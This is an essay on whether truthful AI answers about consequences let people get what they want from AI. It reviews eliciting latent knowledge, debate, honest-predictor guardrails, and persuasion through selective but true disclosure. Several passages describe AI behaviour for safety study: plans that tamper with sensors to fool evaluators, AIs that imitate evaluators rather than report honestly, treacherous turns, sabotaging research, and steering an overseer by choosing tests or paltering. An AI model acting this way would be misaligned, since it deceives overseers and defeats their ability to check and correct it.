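# Whether truthful answers about consequences are enough for people to get what they want from AI

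## The argument and its premises

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. The direct approach is to give a system the same goals as its users, or at least to teach it in detail what they value. This is hard because human values are complicated, people disagree about them, and one person's values often conflict.

Some researchers have looked at an approach in which an AI reliably and truthfully states what each of its possible actions would lead to, and people compare the results and pick the one they like best. The AI would not need to share people's values, or even know them, because people would make the choice themselves.

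The *overseer* is the person or group who questions the AI and decides what it may do. A *consequence* is a state of the world, or a course of events, that an action would bring about. The argument is that truthful answers about consequences are enough for the overseer to get what they want.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on how to develop and govern AI systems that do not lie, sets out a clear version of this division of labour. If a system truthfully shared everything relevant it knew about the likely consequences of its actions, people could leave the predicting to it and decide for themselves, perhaps with the help of AI tools, which consequences mattered most and whether any looked like a problem. The paper describes such a system as "significant progress on alignment", which is well short of a solution.

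A similar request appears in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post about training one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should report the merger. If it expects the merger because the companies' executives have been in long talks, it should report the talks. The owner wants to know whatever the AI knew when it bought the stock, but doesn't ask it to explain its decision.

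### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center, which researches the theory of alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, designed to protect a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and a great many other devices, which together can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. No human knows how to operate them all, so an AI does it.

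The AI works by prediction and search. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch such videos and judge whether the result looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure tries many action sequences to find one that would score well. Most of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but that seems not to matter much, since anyone can look at a video and see whether the diamond is there.

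But they see only the video. One sequence of actions stops the thief, another lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake, and a third ends with a doctored camera feed. All three produce the same reassuring picture and get the same score, so the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but not good enough, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around any set of sensors, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

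The predictor worked out what the camera would show after somebody had tampered with it, and it could hardly have done so without some internal trace of the tampering. The proposal is therefore for the evaluators to ask the AI, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject the plan if the honest answer is "no". They do not have to understand how the thief did it, how the vault works, or what the AI is trying to achieve.

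The evaluators already know that they want the diamond on the pedestal, and they need to learn only where it is. They do not ask "How good are the consequences of this action?" Christiano and colleagues exclude that question from their main proposal, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

The difficulty is getting an honest answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including what its evaluators cannot check. People can train an AI on questions whose answers they are sure of, but an AI that reports what it believes and an AI that works out what its evaluators would believe and reports that would do equally well on those questions. If a thief stole a diamond and fooled the evaluators into thinking it was still there, the second AI would tell them it was safe.

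*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem. It covers training methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour and are indifferent between AIs that perform equally well in training. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation that training did not cover, such a method may produce an AI that imitates its evaluators instead of an honest one. If the evaluators do make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn the pattern in them, every AI that performs as well as possible is an imitator. The first result means that these methods cannot guarantee an honest AI, but it does not show that honest AIs are unlikely. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the AI as well as at its behaviour. Nobody has a method that is known to work in every case, and in 2021 Christiano gave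 perhaps a 50% chance that one exists.

So assuming truthful answers means assuming a lot. The reason to do it anyway is to address a separate question, which is whether people would get what they want if researchers solved ELK.

### Acts, consequences and utilities

The argument has the same form as a textbook decision problem. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) described choice under uncertainty in terms of acts, states of the world, and consequences. A person chooses an act but cannot choose the state of the world, and may be unsure what it is. Together, the act and the state determine a consequence, which Savage defined as "anything that may happen to the person".

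In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the other five and leaves no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet and may waste a good egg.

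If the cook were told for certain whether the egg was rotten, there would be very little left to decide. But if the cook were told only that it had a one in ten chance of being rotten, the cook would still have to weigh a small chance of losing the omelet against the bother of washing a saucer, which can't be done from facts about eggs alone.

Savage's theory does it with numbers. Write *s*ᵢ for the possible states, *P*(*s*ᵢ) for the probability of each, *f*(*s*ᵢ) for the consequence of act *f* in that state, and *u* for the utility function, which measures how much the person wants each consequence. The expected utility of the act is then

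*U*(*f*) = Σᵢ *u*(*f*(*s*ᵢ)) · *P*(*s*ᵢ)

and a rational person chooses the act for which this sum is highest. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, then some pair of *P* and *u* represents them in exactly this way. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, consequences are the target of desire and states are the target of belief, and the theory keeps the two neatly apart.

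The argument about AI divides the formula along that line. The AI supplies the probabilities and describes the consequences. The overseer keeps *u*.

In Savage's theory, *P* and *u* belong to the same person, and *P* represents that person's own beliefs. An overseer who uses the AI's probabilities instead needs a reason to believe them, and the AI's truthfulness would provide one. The theory also guarantees by definition some things that a real overseer has to work for. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and his consequences can include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others, the will of God, or anything else the person might care about. These definitions ensure that the table includes everything important, whereas an AI's answer to a real question is a few sentences or a few pages long and can leave out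 a lot that matters.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the same division for government, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In the system he describes in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators in betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if market estimates clearly showed higher expected welfare with the policy than without it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system that pools both values and information. He thought it pooled information badly, and he wanted to reform only that part.

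Hanson also didn't want to put the experts in charge, because they might do what was good for them and not for everyone else. The same worry applies to an AI that knows far more than its overseer. Futarchy, however, requires somebody to write the nation's values down in advance as a formula, and the market's estimate then determines the policy. In the argument about AI, the overseer looks at the consequences before choosing, so nobody has to write a formula, but every choice needs a person who can read the answers and judge them.

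### Two flood plans

A made-up example shows how the argument is supposed to work and where it might fail. A river town has to choose between two flood plans, and it wants the one with the lowest expected loss, counting building costs and everything else its residents mind. (This is the same as maximizing expected utility, where utility is the negative of loss.) The AI reports that plan A costs 20 to build and leaves a 5% risk of a flood, while plan B costs 10 and leaves a 2% risk but demolishes 300 homes. In the same units, the residents count a flood as a loss of 400 and the demolition of one home as a loss of *w*.

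| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | 20 | 10 |
| Flood risk × 400 | 5% × 400 = 20 | 2% × 400 = 8 |
| Homes lost × *w* | 0 | 300*w* |
| Total | 40 | 18 + 300*w* |
| Total if *w* = 0.05 | 40 | 33 |
| Total if *w* = 0.1 | 40 | 48 |

Plan B is ahead by 7 at 0.05 per home, and plan A is ahead by 8 at 0.1 per home. The two plans tie when 300*w* equals 22, so *w* is a little over 0.073 per home.

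The AI's report is the same in both cases. It contains five numbers (two building costs, two risks and a count of homes), and two towns with opposite preferences could use it to reach opposite decisions, each correct for that town. The other two numbers, 400 and *w*, come from the residents. The weight a town gives to a flood affects how high *w* can be before the town rejects the demolitions. If a town counted a flood as 1,000 instead of 400, the total would be 70 for plan A and 30 + 300*w* for plan B, and the town would accept the demolitions at any *w* up to about 0.133 per home. An AI would need to know both weights to choose on a town's behalf, but not to report the consequences.

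This is why the argument is appealing, and given the example's numbers, there is nothing wrong with it. But the example assumes that the right people received the right numbers and then got the plan they chose.

### Seven premises

Written out in full, the argument needs seven premises.

1. The AI's answers are truthful and informative. They assert nothing false, and they convey what the AI knows that the overseer would find relevant. If the residents ask what plan B would do to the riverside district and the AI replies that the district would be drier, the answer may be true, but it is not informative.

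2. People can take in enough of the answers. Five numbers are easy. A real flood plan would affect thousands of people for decades, and a full account of it might be longer than anyone could read.

3. People ask about everything they would care about. If nobody thinks to ask about homes, and the AI does not bring them up, plan B appears to cost 18 against plan A's 40. The more an AI volunteers, the less depends on this premise.

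4. People's choice follows the facts and not the presentation. A 2% risk of a flood is a 98% chance of staying dry. If the town would pick plan B under one description and plan A under the other, then whoever chose the wording made the decision.

5. What people care about lies in the consequences described. Some residents might be willing to lose the homes if the town had voted on it, and unwilling if an engineer had decided for them, although the river and the houses end up the same.

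6. People can judge those consequences now, or can safely postpone judgment. The example supposes that the town has a value for *w*. Real residents may have no idea what it should be, and working it out may take longer than the river allows.

7. People can put their choice into effect. Somebody has to draw up the plans, and somebody has to build the one that wins. A town that would have liked a third plan best does not get it if only A and B ever reach the ballot.

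The argument can work even if these premises don't all hold perfectly. For example, a resident who misreads plan A's building cost as 21 still chooses correctly at either of the weights in the table. But a large enough error in any one premise can change the decision, even if every answer the AI gave is true.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

How strong each premise needs to be depends on which of two claims people want the argument to prove. The *modest claim* is that truthful answers about consequences let people prevent disaster. The *strong claim* is that such answers let people get what they want. People can easily argue for one claim and end up believing the other.

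Suppose the town also had a plan C, which costs 1 and makes a flood certain. Its total is 401, and it loses to plan A whatever anyone thinks a home is worth. One truthful answer is enough for the residents to reject it, even if they still disagree about *w*. The same is true of the vault and of the example question that *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives, "will this action lead to murder?" Now suppose that the town values homes at 0.1 each and ends up with plan B because the ballot was badly worded. Its total is 48, when plan A would have given it 40. This is not a disaster, so the modest claim still holds, but the strong claim fails because the town preferred plan A.

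Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to simple, unambiguous questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They also sketch how such answers might be enough to reach desirable outcomes, if AI systems kept people safe and people left the hard questions to their wiser future selves. They say that this sketch is imprecise and may not describe something desirable. *Truthful AI* comes closest to the stronger claim when it proposes asking questions whose truthful answers would provide everything one had hoped to get from an aligned system, but it immediately adds that an AI might not be able to answer such fuzzy questions.

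The modest claim needs only weaker versions of the premises. The overseer has to ask about a fairly short list of terrible things, which most people already agree are terrible, and the only power required is the power to refuse. The claim also requires that the overseer have at least one tolerable option left after refusing. That option may be doing nothing, but doing nothing would not be safe for the town, because the river would keep rising.

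## How research on latent knowledge, debate and honest predictors uses the argument

In the vault, the evaluators use honest answers to reject plans. A rejected plan gets a bad score even if its video looks good, so the search has to find a better one. Christiano and colleagues see achieving a good future as similar to protecting the diamond, so they think people might be able to guide even a very powerful AI in the same way.

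### People who only look safe

Suppose an AI proposes a plan, and the predicted footage shows people leading healthy, ordinary lives. Christiano and colleagues list several histories that would produce this footage other than the one any viewer would assume, in which the AI met these people's needs, they went on living, and working cameras recorded them. The data might not come from the camera. The camera's light sensors might have failed, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture of a person. The figures might be automata, or actors pretending to be happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

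All of these histories require somebody to do extra work. A screen in front of a camera could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their business, somebody made sure that it would. The evaluators therefore need to ask why the footage looks normal. The authors would not mind if the AI attributed a trick to chance, as long as it didn't claim that the ordinary explanation was true.

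This lets the evaluators avoid some hard questions. If somebody replaces a chair piece by piece while its owner looks away, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair. But the claim that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it is plainly false, and an honest AI would not make it.

The authors argue that if the world is going in a good direction, a powerful AI shouldn't raise questions about life and well-being that nobody knows how to answer. If it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy and happy, then "something has already gone wrong", and the evaluators can reject the plan without resolving the ambiguity.

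They apply the same thinking to an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the AI builds one from scratch, there may be no clear answer to whether that arrangement of atoms is a strawberry. But the evaluators can ask where it came from. Unlike one built from scratch, an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

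This is a good argument for the modest claim, because nearly everyone agrees about the clear cases and an evaluator who rejects all the unclear ones will rarely let a disaster through. It is weaker support for the strong claim, because people may want some of the outcomes that this evaluator rejects. For example, a patient might be glad to have electronics replace damaged brain tissue, but that closely resembles the last case on the list of bad histories. The authors would leave such questions to people's wiser future selves. They also admit that honest answers to narrow questions would not reveal subtle manipulation, and they sketch a separate remedy for that.

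The claim that there is "a good chance" narrow answers are enough is a judgment about which questions people need answered, and the paper doesn't try to prove it. It tells most readers to focus on a different reason for starting with narrow questions, which is that doing so would make sense even if people later had to solve a more ambitious version of the problem.

### Asking about consequences in general

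*Truthful AI* covers a wider range of questions and states that truthfulness alone does not make an AI safe. In one of its examples, an AI that tries to maximize its owner's bank balance while remaining truthful might steal from other people's accounts, and it would not have to lie unless somebody asked about the theft. Safety has to come from what people ask and what they do with the answers.

In the paper's proposal, people judge the predicted consequences of actions, and developers use those judgments to train an agent that acts in the world. People then wouldn't have to approve every action. But the agent would have to learn from examples what people approve of, and the argument was supposed to make that kind of learning unnecessary. The examples would at least be better than usual, because the people who supplied them would have known what each action led to.

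The guarantee would also have to require more than avoiding falsehoods, because an AI could avoid them by refusing every question, and a very useful answer would fail if it got one unimportant detail wrong. The paper suggests that the better target may be an AI that does its best to be both truthful and informative.

Some of the questions in the paper go well beyond consequences. For example, the owner could ask which action they would most prefer if they could see the result and think about it for a long time under good conditions. A truthful answer would be very valuable, but the AI would need to know a great deal about what the owner values to give one, so it would no longer be supplying just the facts.

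The owner could also ask about the AI itself. Researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI with its own goals behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. The paper proposes asking the AI whether it would, in any situation, knowingly do something the owner would disapprove of if they knew the facts. An AI waiting for its chance should, in some sense, know that the answer is yes. But a real system may have many interacting parts and understand its own workings poorly, so developers might need much better tools for looking inside it before they could train it to answer such a question truthfully.

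### Debate

Both of these proposals need a source of honest answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that might train AIs to provide them, even on subjects the human trainer doesn't understand.

The game has five rules:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements.
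4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which AI won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each AI tries to maximize its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

The judge also needs an instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. According to the paper, only experiments can show whether it is true in any particular setting.

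"AI safety via debate" illustrates its game with the question of where to go on vacation. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first AI then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge never thought to ask about passports, but the information came out because one of the AIs could win by mentioning it.

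A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would also have to cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and much else. "AI safety via debate" argues that a short debate can replace the full comparison if both AIs are good enough at picking their strongest line of argument. The winning line is then evidence about all the other lines, just as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

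They make this precise by replacing the judge with a computer program *H* that gives a quick yes or no. (Here "quick" means polynomial time, so that the running time does not explode as the question gets longer.) If a single AI offers evidence *x* for its answer to question *q*, the program can confirm any answer for which

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

is true, meaning that some piece of evidence passes the check. These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. An opponent who may make one reply *y* changes the condition to

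∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

so the evidence now has to survive every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose an AI states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one of the halves must also be wrong, and its opponent says which. The AI then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, and a judge who could never have counted all the primes can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime.

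The authors call these results analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play, and its judge is a program designed for the problem, whereas a human judge may have biases that a clever debater can exploit. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it. This is encouraging, but the debaters could only show the judge real pixels, and most of what a debater tells a person is harder to check.

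To train an AI that acts, such as one that operates a robot, the authors would hold one debate for each action. After training, the AI would answer or act without a debate. This differs from the flood example, where the residents looked at the consequences of both plans before choosing. In debate, the judges choose during training, and people have to hope that what the AI learned from those choices carries over to new cases.

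### Questions that mix facts and values

The judge in the vacation debate used both facts about passports and a liking for warm weather, and this mix was deliberate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell say that values are entangled with many facts, and that people who build machine learning models cannot cleanly separate the two. For example, a rule that refers to gender needs a model that recognizes gender correctly. They cite a test of commercial gender classifiers that were wrong about 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Applying a fair rule with one of those classifiers would give unfair results.

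The same thing can happen when an AI reports consequences. Before it can report that "Plan B demolishes 300 homes", somebody has to decide whether a houseboat or an empty cottage counts as a home. If the AI counts differently from the residents, they will multiply their *w* by the wrong number. The division of labour can still work, because the residents could ask how the AI counted, but the AI has to know something about what people care about before it can describe consequences in useful terms.

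Debate therefore also has to handle questions about what is better or worse. Irving and Askell want the AI to give the answer a person would reach in what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, with unlimited knowledge and time and after correcting for their biases. They expect people to disagree even then. When an answer depends on such a disagreement, they want the AI to choose something reasonable on either view, or do nothing while people think it over. They believe inaction is usually an adequate fallback for long-term safety, but admit that it isn't always an option, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other.

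More recent work on debate has a more modest goal. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made honesty the starting point of its 2025 alignment research agenda. Its alignment team thinks that honesty, at least on some subjects, is probably necessary for a superintelligent system to be safe, because a deceptive system could hide information that people need. The team also thinks that many of the ways a misaligned AI could do large-scale harm depend on deception. And people could use an honest AI to guard against many other kinds of harm by asking it whether a proposed course of action might cause any.

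The team has practical reasons too. It finds honesty relatively easy to define precisely, and people can sometimes verify it. Developers could also have honest AIs work on the rest of alignment without worrying that the AIs would sabotage the research. But the team says honesty isn't enough reason to trust the AIs' research, since an honest researcher can be wrong. Similarly, an honest "no" to the question about harm means that the AI doesn't expect any, but people still need some reason to think it would know.

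*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show to rely on this kind of honesty. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

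The developer has to defend four claims. Training must have brought both debaters close to their best possible play. The AI must then make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases. Further training must keep that fraction small while the AI is in use. Finally, an AI with that error rate must be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome.

This last claim limits the method to low-stakes work. If no single decision can do more than 10 units of damage, and the AI makes 50 decisions before its next round of training, the total damage is at most 500. A company can plan for a loss of that size, but the calculation doesn't help if one bad decision could be a catastrophe. The authors also assume that the human judgments used in training are reliable enough, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

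The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgments, so the AI might advise on how to store data but not on where people should live. Debate began as a way to learn what people want, but the sketch uses it to stop an AI from sabotaging research.

### A predictor with a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating prediction and action from the start, with a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. This system could help human scientists, and help researchers build more capable AI more safely. It could also serve as a *guardrail* for other AIs by estimating the probability that an action would cause various harms and blocking the action if the risk was more than people would tolerate.

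A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), develops the theory. It describes a predictor that takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. The estimate is meant to match the probability that perfect Bayesian reasoning would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. The paper calls such a predictor honest because its answers don't depend on the effects they will have. The predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or it has too little computing power.

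The training data separate what somebody said from what is true. If a website says that a bridge is safe, the data record that the website said it. That the bridge is safe is a separate statement, which might help explain why the website said so, and people can ask the predictor about it directly. This is meant to prevent the failure described in research on latent knowledge, where an AI reports what its evaluators would believe. The authors say it solves only part of that problem, because a system might have internal beliefs that it cannot put into words.

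The predictor is "disinterested" because training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. It might predict that announcing a bank's failure would cause a run on the bank, but training would give it no reason to favour a prediction that caused or prevented the run.

Goals come in only with the software around the predictor, where people can inspect them. The designers choose a harmful event *H* and describe it in ordinary language. Before the software releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the answer goes out and the probability of *H* if it doesn't. The software compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

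log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers also choose. If releasing an answer would double the risk of *H* from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the difference is about 0.69. The software would withhold the answer if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% gives nearly the same difference, about 0.70, although it adds a hundred times as much risk. A designer who cared about the number of extra disasters would have to keep this in mind.

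Suppose the river town screened its flood plans with a rule like this, and doing nothing would leave a 30% risk of a flood. If *H* is "the town floods", the rule blocks plan C, which makes a flood certain, and passes plans A and B, which lower the risk. That is useful, but the town still can't use the rule to choose between A and B. If *H* is "the town demolishes more than 200 homes", the rule blocks plan B, even for a town that counts each home as 0.05 and would be better off with B. The outcome would therefore depend on who wrote *H*, even if the predictor were always right.

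Bengio and colleagues say people should make this choice because it is a judgment about values. They also think a definition of harm that a powerful AI couldn't get around would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough, because the predictor isn't trained to get around it.

### The safety bound

Even if nobody rewards a predictor for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit that the designers have set. It then proves that, at any point in training,

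probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible untrained predictors are sorted into groups whose members have about the same training score, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

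The proof is short. Whatever score the predictor has at a given moment, the chance that it is dangerous is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all scores can't be higher than that. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is the difficult part.

The authors argue that *R* is small because a serious harm would usually require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

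The paper says that the chatbot figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't need the mistakes to be independent. But without independence the fraction could be far larger. A predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery might underestimate it in every conversation, and if all 10,000 mistakes always occurred together, the fraction would be one in a hundred. According to the paper, errors this broad would probably give a predictor a different training score. That may be true, but *R* is the largest fraction at any score, including bad ones. The paper also says that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Testers could show that a proposed value of *R* was too low by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that the value was right.

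Even a low bound would leave several assumptions. First, the ideal predictor must be safe behind the guardrail. The rule for single answers does not guarantee this, because small increases could add up over many answers. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of *H*, the total increase would be 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Second, withholding an answer must be the cautious choice, which it would not be for a doctor in an emergency. Third, the people who choose the data and the starting assumptions must not have rigged them to produce a harmful predictor.

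The bound covers only harm that comes from the predictor's misalignment. It does not cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse accurate predictions. The theorem also measures safety by the ideal predictor's beliefs rather than by what would really happen, and even the ideal predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Agents built around the predictor and groups of interacting predictors are left to future work, so the theorem does not yet establish the safety of the use proposed in the 2025 paper, in which the predictor determines what a powerful agent may do.

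### Where the versions differ

| | Who asks | What they ask | Who sets the standard of harm | Which claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues | People evaluating a plan | Whether things are as they appear | The evaluators, using clear cases | Modest, with a sketch of the strong claim |
| *Truthful AI* | The AI's owner | What an action would lead to, or what the owner would prefer on reflection | The owner, perhaps with AI tools | Progress towards the strong claim |
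| Debate, Irving and colleagues | The trainers | Any question, including what to do | The judge | Strong, if lying is harder than refuting a lie |
| Honesty agenda, UK AISI | Developers and other users | Whether an action might cause harm | Left open | Modest |
| Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues | Software around the predictor | How much an answer would raise the risk of a named harm | The designers | Modest |

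Who asks the questions matters a lot. The software in Scientist AI asks its question before every release, so nobody has to remember to, but it asks only about the harm the designers named. A debater can raise something nobody had thought of, as with the passport, but only if it expects the judge to care.

The versions that stay closest to the original division of labour, in which the AI supplies facts and people supply values, also make the modest claim. When researchers try to give people everything they want, they start to ask the AI about values too. In the debate proposal, a person asks the AI where to go on vacation, and in *Truthful AI*, the AI is asked what its owner would prefer after long thought. Even the plan to leave hard questions to future people relies on an AI to predict what those people would say.

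## What a truthful answer has to contain

All of these proposals rely on the first premise, that the AI's answers are truthful and informative. Suppose a resident of the river town asks the AI what plan B would do. The plan costs 10, leaves a 2% risk of a flood and demolishes 300 homes. The answer could meet any of four standards, which are easy to confuse.

A *truthful* answer asserts nothing false. "Plan B costs half as much as plan A and leaves a lower risk of flooding" is truthful, but a builder who wanted the contract would say the same thing.

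An *honest* answer reports what the AI believes. If the AI has an old map that shows only 200 homes in the way, the answer "200 homes" is honest but false.

An *informative* answer also conveys what the AI knows and the resident would find relevant, so it has to mention the homes.

A *complete* answer conveys everything the AI knows about a plan's consequences, including how noisy each street would be during construction and how many river eels would be displaced. Hardly anybody wants that much detail, and people who ask for the whole truth about a plan usually mean an informative answer.

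*Truthful AI* defines truthfulness and honesty as rules that hold for every statement *S*:

- Truthful: if the AI states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the AI states *S*, then the AI believes *S*.

An AI that says nothing obeys both rules, so they cover only half of what people want. People also want the AI to state a truth whenever somebody asks about it. The paper compares the two halves to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound system proves only truths and a complete one can prove all of them.

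The rule about truth is also too strict, since an answer that gave 301 homes instead of 300 would break it. The paper therefore proposes a looser standard for regulating AI that would penalise only *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as such.

The paper argues for regulating truthfulness rather than honesty because outsiders can compare a statement with the world, whereas nobody can reliably read an AI's beliefs. An honesty rule could also backfire. If training rewarded an AI both for making a false statement and for believing what it stated, the AI might learn to believe the falsehood. But an AI can't report a truth it doesn't know, so research on latent knowledge aims for honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide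 for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses are then always right.

One definition of an honest answer is the answer the AI thinks most probable. This works well for "How many homes would plan B demolish?" but badly for "Will the town flood?" The most probable answer to the second question is "no" under both plan A and plan B, and it would still be "no" under a plan with a 49% risk of flooding. An informative answer about a risk has to give the probability.

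### The prosecutor's investigation

An AI that shares everything it knows can still steer its overseer if it decides what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both mistakes equally, so she is willing to convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

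The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena. But the law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

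| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points to guilt, judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Test points to innocence, judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the test points to guilt, the defendant is guilty in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. (If she needed slightly more than an even chance, the prosecutor could pick a test that implicated 29 innocent people instead of 30, and he would lose only one conviction.)

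The judge gets 70 of the 100 cases right, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. Without the test, she would acquit everybody and also get 70 right. The prosecutor told her nothing false, hid nothing and didn't exploit any error in her reasoning. His report changed her verdict in 60 cases without making her more accurate.

An AI that wanted approval for its plans could do the same. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are harmless, and the AI can choose the safety test. If the overseer minds approving a harmful plan as much as rejecting a harmless one, the AI can pick a test that gets 60 plans approved, half of them harmful. An overseer worried about a catastrophe would demand much more than an even chance that a plan is harmless. If she requires at least a 99% chance, the AI's best test passes the 30 harmless plans and an average of about 0.3 harmful ones. A cautious overseer therefore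 keeps most of her protection against disaster, which is what the modest claim needs. The AI can have much more influence over everyday choices between tolerable plans, where people have no reason to be so strict.

The judge could also protect herself by announcing in advance that she will convict only after an investigation that settles whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor would then run one, since a 30% chance of conviction is better than none. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model she can't do this, because he chooses the investigation and she can only respond to the result. A real overseer might be able to, but she would have to know what other tests the AI could have run. Making the AI a little better aligned may not be enough either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce the information that passes between them.

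### Misleading people with true statements

An AI that has all the facts can choose which ones to mention. If a resident asked whether anybody would lose their home under plan B, the AI might reply that the town has never demolished a home to build flood defences. That could be true, and it might reassure the resident.

Psychologists call this *paltering*. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. The researchers tested it with 80 students, who each played the owner of land worth $36–44 million as a housing site and more than $60 million as a commercial site. The students earned more real money for a higher sale price. The researchers trained people to play buyers from a firm that built housing, but these buyers planned to use the site commercially. Every seller asked the buyer whether he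 planned to use it that way. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and the rest paltered, starting with the true statement that they had only ever developed residential property before.

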